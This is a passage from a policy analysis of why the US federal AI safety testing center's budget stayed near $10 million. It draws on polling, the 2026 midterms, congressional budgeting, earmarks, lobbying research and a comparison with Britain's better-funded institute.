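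Those other issues also compete with AI safety for money. Wlezien found that when the Soviet threat made Americans want more defence spending, they wanted somewhat less spending on social programmes. In October 2026, voters of both parties wanted the next Congress to focus on living costs and Iran (Associated Press, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, 2026). Wlezien did not study anything like AI safety, but a war and high prices seem unlikely to make voters want more spending on it.

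Some of the new concern was about risks that institutes do not study. When Navigator asked people for their two biggest worries about AI, 44 per cent chose safety and security, a category that included scams as well as cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. Thirty-five per cent chose the economy, and the same share chose effects on society such as fake content. Worry about environmental effects, such as data centers' water use, was also growing quickly, and testing models for bioweapons risks does not address it. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53 per cent of Americans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier.

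### No party to vote for

Even voters who ranked AI as their top issue would have had trouble choosing a party on that basis. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. It found that 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

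Other pollsters that month disagreed about which party was ahead on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll. Rasmussen gave Democrats a significant advantage. Differences in wording and samples could explain the conflict, as could many people guessing because they had no firm view.

Voters were unhappy with how political leaders handled AI. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67 per cent disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters thought that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. But the disapproval of Trump's handling of AI may mostly reflect a general disapproval of him, and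 it doesn't show that Democrats would gain votes by funding a testing center.

Annenberg's survey also suggests that voters did not yet see a clear difference between the parties on AI regulation. It asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than him. Twenty-four per cent thought she would have handled AI regulation about the same, the highest share for any of the eight. Only 6 or 7 per cent of Democrats and Republicans gave that answer on immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the survey, sees this as an opportunity for whichever party can persuade people that it has the right approach. Until one does, voters can't reward or punish either party for its position on AI regulation.

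### Did AI move votes in November 2026?

In *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, Curi (2026) called the midterm elections the first test of how voters feel about the AI race. Democrats won control of Congress, but mostly on other issues. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten people who voted named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. The remaining three in ten were spread across all other issues, including AI.

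Data centers were the AI issue that mattered most in the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to them helped shape key races. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated the Republican senator Jon Husted, and a CBS News exit poll (2026) found that people who opposed data center construction in their community voted for Brown. The poll doesn't establish that data centers changed anyone's vote, because Brown also led among younger voters and those who rated the economy badly, and many opponents of data centers may have been planning to vote Democratic anyway.

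A candidate would be foolish to ignore opposition to data centers. Annenberg found that 49 per cent of Americans opposed new ones in their area and 21 per cent supported them. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that by September most people wanted to slow or stop construction, with energy and water use among their concerns. But a politician who responds to that pressure will look at electricity prices and planning permission, since a larger budget for NIST would not help.

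The defeat of candidates backed by the AI industry is slightly better evidence that voters wanted rules. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans supported by these super PACs (campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums) lost. Public First, a rival group that favours AI safeguards, called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans generally did badly that year, so many of these candidates might have lost whoever backed them. A fair test would compare them with similar Republicans whom the industry did not support.

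The industry's groups did think they had a problem with public opinion. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they changed tactics before election day in response to a backlash from both parties.

### Could voters know about the $10 million?

Hardly any voter could know what the US center receives. The figure isn't in the spending law itself, and it is less than one dollar in every 700,000 of federal spending. Wlezien's results suggest that news of a proposed increase would not have made much difference either, because people responded to what Congress appropriated and showed no separate response to what presidents requested or agencies spent.

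Voters who don't know the figure could still have pressed for more spending, because people can react sensibly to policies they know little about. In *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, a Niskanen Center interview with Soroka and Wlezien, Soroka accepts that research on how uninformed the public is "is partly correct", but points to many times when public opinion as a whole still responded sensibly to a change in policy. A voter who has heard only that Washington is doing little about AI can reasonably ask it to do more.

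A general impression creates only a general demand, though, and a president can respond to it with an executive order, a voluntary agreement with companies or a speech. All of these get more news coverage than a budget line at a standards agency. Support for authorizing the institute was also weaker than support for rules, so there was less pressure for the institute specifically.

Britain's institute has about eight times the budget of the American one. If people adjusted their demands to institute budgets, one might expect the British to be more satisfied, yet about eight in ten still want mandatory safety testing. There is no sign that the public has noticed the extra money, but the comparison is rough, because the British may want more to begin with and the polls in the two countries used different questions.

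### Had budgets begun to follow by late 2026?

Some budgets started to rise in the year that concern grew, but in the United States the timing does not fit well with public pressure as the cause. The administration requested $27 million in April 2026, and that August AI was still a top-five priority for only 11 per cent of Americans. The demand for regulation that Annenberg measured in the spring may have made the request easier to defend, but the surge in concern came later and cannot have caused it. Jay Obernolte, the leading advocate in Congress of a larger budget, cited the attack on Hugging Face rather than polling.

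The timing fits better in Britain, where the Treasury promised the institute another £120 million in October, after the summer's incidents. But the incidents alarmed ministers as well as voters, and may have persuaded ministers to spend more without any pressure from the public. The same problem arises in studies of defence spending, because a more threatening Soviet Union would have worried members of Congress as well as the public.

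The next test in the United States is the final 2027 appropriation. If Congress grants the $27 million and people still ask for more regulation, they may want far more than they got, or they may not have heard about the increase. Pollsters could distinguish these explanations only by asking about spending before and after the decision, and they would have to run the first survey very soon.

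## What in government kept the budgets small?

Voters put little pressure on Congress, which left it free to either keep the US center at $10 million a year or give it more. The best-supported explanation for the flat budget is that Congress usually starts each year's budget from the last one. Industry lobbying and the Trump administration's dislike of regulation explain the lack of binding AI rules better than they explain the small testing budget, because the administration and at least one leading AI company have asked for more money for the center.

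### Starting from last year's figure

Congressional appropriators usually start with the previous year's sum and argue about changes to it, so a program that starts small tends to stay small unless someone powerful pushes for more. The center's supporters have little basis for seeking an increase, because no authorizing law sets a higher figure and the center has no line of its own in the spending law.

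The center also competes for limited money, so any increase has to come from something else in the same spending bill. The Senate's draft for 2027 gives $81.06 billion to a group of agencies that includes NIST, the FBI, the federal prisons and NASA, down from $82.4 billion in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Census Bureau now needs much more money to prepare for the 2030 census. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes balancing "competing priorities" with "limited resources".

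Inertia can explain why the institute's budget stayed at $10 million for three years, but Congress can override it. The continuing act that froze most budgets in 2025 increased funding for two Justice Department accounts, so lawmakers could have made an exception for the institute too.

The 2026 bill is stronger evidence against a purely procedural explanation, because Congress used it to fund other AI programs. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* reports that the bill included $30 million in new money for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. The resource began as a pilot in 2024 and, like the center, had no law of its own, but it still got three times the center's budget. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, got a 25 per cent increase to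 $235 million.

The center could therefore have received a larger sum even though it was new and unauthorized. Its budget stayed small because nobody with enough power in Congress made it a priority.

### $405 million for named projects

The center's budget may be small partly because its work gives members of Congress little to show their voters. NIST's 2026 research account includes $405.3 million in earmarks, according to Gates and Szakal. That is almost a third of the account and about 40 times what Congress allowed the center. Another $257.9 million in earmarks went to construction.

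Earmarks have local beneficiaries. Strategic Partnerships, a consulting firm, lists projects including a health science complex at the University of Maine and a research building at the University of Kentucky. These look like construction earmarks rather than part of the $405.3 million. Maine is the home state of Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Kentucky is the home state of Hal Rogers, who chairs the House subcommittee responsible for NIST. A member who wins a new building for a local university can publicly take credit for it. Testing an unreleased AI model helps no district in particular, and the public may never hear about it.

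The earmarks also show that Congress could have afforded a bigger center. The House version for 2027 sets aside $274.6 million for earmarks in NIST's research account, and the center's requested increase equals about 6 per cent of that. The House would cut NIST's laboratories to $725.4 million. Together the two sums make exactly $1 billion, which suggests that the House chose a round total and then divided it, so that more money for earmarks meant less for the laboratories.

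However, earmarks probably didn't take money that would otherwise have gone to the center. NIST had no earmarks in 2025, and the center's budget stayed at $10 million. This is weak evidence because budgets were frozen that year, but lawmakers who lose an earmark also have no particular reason to give the money to AI testing. The earmarks are better used as evidence of what motivates appropriators.

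### Whose preferences does US policy follow?

Business groups may also have kept the budget down. The best-known evidence that they can outweigh the public is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Gilens and Page. Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether Americans favoured a particular policy change, and checked whether each change happened within four years.

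Gilens and Page measured how closely these outcomes followed the preferences of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income, and interest groups. In the table, a larger number means that policy followed a group's preferences more closely.

| Group | Considered alone | Considered with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
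| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem influential when considered alone, but almost all of that influence disappears once richer people and organised groups are included in the analysis. Gilens and Page conclude that average citizens get what they want mostly when either of those groups wants it too.

The main criticism is that the data can't cleanly separate the influence of the two groups. Bashir (2015) points out that middle-income and rich Americans want much the same things. The correlation between their preferences is 0.94 in the raw data, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Because the groups agree so often, few cases can show which one politicians were following, and chance can make one group appear to have nearly all the influence.

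Bashir tested Gilens and Page's method on simulated data in which average citizens had more than half as much influence as the rich. In over 20 per cent of trials, it still estimated that average citizens had practically none. Gilens and Page published a reply disputing the simulation. Their model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in policy outcomes.

Bashir also found that when average citizens and the rich disagreed, each group got its way about equally often. But Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that looking only at disagreements produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in part of the data disappears or reverses in the whole. Enns mainly criticises earlier research by Gilens, but the same problem could affect Bashir's comparison.

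When at least 80 per cent of middle-income Americans favoured a change, it happened within four years only 47 per cent of the time. For the rich, the figure was 52 per cent. These simpler figures are more useful for AI, and they don't depend on separating the groups' influence. In March 2024, 81 per cent of Americans wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use. On that record, Congress might well not have passed such a requirement by March 2028, even without special resistance from the AI industry.

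The study is less informative about the center's budget because its survey questions were about whether people favoured a change in policy, not how much money a small office should receive. Applying the theory to the center would also require evidence that rich people or business groups wanted its budget kept low.

### Business power on quiet issues

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) fits the center's situation better because it explains what happens when the public isn't paying attention. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers can lead to layoffs and change who controls large companies, but voters seldom follow the rules that govern them. Organised managers therefore usually got the rules they wanted.

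Culpepper attributes this more to managers' ability to lobby and lawmakers' deference to managers' expertise than to campaign donations. Those advantages shrink when an issue draws public attention, because politicians can then lose votes by siding with business. Gilens and Page credit an older version of the idea to the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who suggested that business groups tend to prevail when a conflict involves few people and gets little attention.

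Few issues get less public attention than one office's share of NIST's budget, and AI companies know far more about their models than members of Congress do. The companies would therefore have been well placed to get a small center if they had wanted one. But Culpepper's theory predicts that business will get what it wants on such issues, so the theory can explain the center's small budget only if the companies wanted a small one.

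### What AI companies lobby for

AI lobbying grew quickly while the center's budget stayed flat. In *Generative Influence*, a report from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) count 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 figure was 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the lobbying activity in 2025.

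The count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles even once. Many of these lobbyists worked for hospitals, retailers or banks, which may have no view on how the government tests frontier models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the chip company Nvidia together spent more on lobbying from July to September 2026 than the center receives in a year. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the other three companies' spending at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026).

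Much of this lobbying was about rules. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) identifies federal pre-emption of state AI laws as a dominant subject of lobbying in 2025, when Congress considered adding it to a large tax and spending law. A company has a much stronger financial reason to lobby over whether it must obey 50 sets of state rules than over $10 million for voluntary tests. There is no public sign that any leading developer lobbied to keep the center's budget down.

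### Election spending on both sides

The industry's election money is also poor evidence of a united campaign against AI safety. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterms. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, but Stan describes two networks with opposing aims.

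Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who helped write New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, which wanted stronger rules, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

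After the primaries, AI groups mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) finds that most of the money crypto and AI groups spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. In October even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

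A super PAC can influence Congress without winning elections. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power comes from lawmakers' fear of becoming a target, and the same could be true of AI groups. This fear may have made some members reluctant to support binding rules. But it can't explain the center's first budgets, because Leading the Future launched in August 2025, after Congress had provided $10 million twice.

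### Why companies might want a bigger center

Some companies whose models the center tests have supported it. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money, and several developers signed the 2024 letter urging Congress to authorize it. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, signed the April 2026 funding letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published.

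None of the largest AI developers signed the April letter in their own name, and signing a letter takes much less effort than sustained lobbying. Still, OpenAI's request and the trade group's signature are direct evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole wanted a weak center.

A company can oppose binding rules and still sincerely want a better-funded federal testing center. The center's staff can find dangerous flaws before a model is released, and their involvement may reassure customers. A strong federal center could also help companies argue that state laws are unnecessary. The draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan already combines a permanent center with limits on those laws.

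The industry may still have kept the center small indirectly, by lobbying against safety rules. If Congress had required companies to pass safety tests, some agency would have needed inspectors, lawyers and many more technical staff. It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered, since Congress often fails to pass popular laws anyway.

### Growth, China and voluntary promises

The Trump administration also favours AI development over regulation. According to the Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, Trump has made AI central to his economic agenda and opposes slowing data center construction because he fears losing the American lead over China. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69 per cent of Americans agreed that staying ahead of China was important, so the public shares at least part of that aim.

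The administration showed its preference for voluntary commitments most clearly in September 2026, when it accepted AI companies' promises of outside assessments and stricter internal controls instead of imposing new rules. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", the Associated Press reported on ABC News. The agreement let the administration respond publicly to the summer's incidents without a law or any obvious cost to taxpayers.

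The administration has found much larger sums for projects that fit its aims. In July it pledged $5 billion for using AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), even though overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. The pledge is 500 times the center's yearly budget, though it may cover several years.

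But the same administration asked Congress to more than double the center's budget. NIST's slides on the request present the center as a way to achieve "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The administration wanted to expand testing partly because of its rivalry with China, which makes it hard to argue that this rivalry kept the budget small.

The timing is also evidence against blaming the Trump administration's aims for the small budget. The institute received its first $10 million under Joe Biden, whose administration was more willing to regulate AI. Trump's priorities may explain why his first full budget request didn't increase the center's funding, but they explain much better why the center now studies Chinese models and why companies face so few federal rules.

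### Answering public concern in other ways

Governments can also respond to worries about AI without funding an institute, by passing laws, issuing executive orders or giving the work to another agency. A government that does so may be making a much larger effort than its small institute budget suggests.

Export controls are the clearest American example. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2027, up from $235 million in 2026. The increase would be about 18 times the center's yearly budget. Some of the bureau's work concerns advanced AI, including trying to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips to China. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

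Intelligence agencies could also be spending more than the center's whole budget on the classified cyber testing that Trump ordered in June, without the public knowing.

Cheaper alternatives to funding an institute may matter more politically. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills by October 2026, about half of them aimed at reducing harm, according to a count that the Project On Government Oversight cites. A bill lets its sponsor respond to public concern even if it never passes. State laws such as New York's RAISE Act may also reduce the pressure on Washington.

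Most of these measures serve a different purpose from the center's work, which weakens this explanation. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of many technologies, but stopping chips from reaching China does not reveal whether an American model can help someone make a biological weapon. There is also no evidence that Congress denied the center money because another agency was already testing models. The administration requested the center's increase in April, before the June order, and did not withdraw the request afterwards.

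### Which explanations fit Britain?

The UK institute has about eight times the US center's budget, even though Britain shares many of the conditions that might seem to explain why the American budget is small. The UK institute also has no statute, tests models only with the companies' consent and deals with many of the same developers. British ministers also want AI to bring growth, and they set aside the binding rules they had promised. Industry influence and a preference for voluntary arrangements therefore can't explain why Britain spends so much more on testing, though they may explain why both countries lack binding rules.

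Budget inertia fits both countries, given where each budget started. Britain began with £100 million in start-up money, while the American institute began with $10 million that no president had requested. Neither government then planned much change, so inertia preserved a difference that already existed.

Procedure also affects how quickly a government can change a budget. In 2026, the British and American governments both decided that their institutes needed more money. Britain's Treasury could promise another £120 million on its own authority, while the Trump administration's April request still needed Congress's approval in December. Earmarks can't explain the size of the British budget, because MPs don't divide departmental money among local projects.

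The United States may spend less than Britain partly because it can rely on its power over AI companies. Most leading developers are American, so the US government can order them to withdraw a model or ask them not to share it with a foreign government. Britain has much less power over them, so its ministers may see a well-funded institute as a way to gain access that the US government can demand, since expert tests give companies a reason to cooperate. This motive is plausible but undocumented, and the US government still needs good tests to know when to intervene.

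Britain's institute has also grown while the government spent money elsewhere. The Treasury announced £295 million for biological and cyber defences alongside the £120 million. Comparing Britain with the United States is harder because neither government appears to publish what its intelligence agencies spend on testing AI models. The US center's budget is small, but total US spending on such tests may not be.
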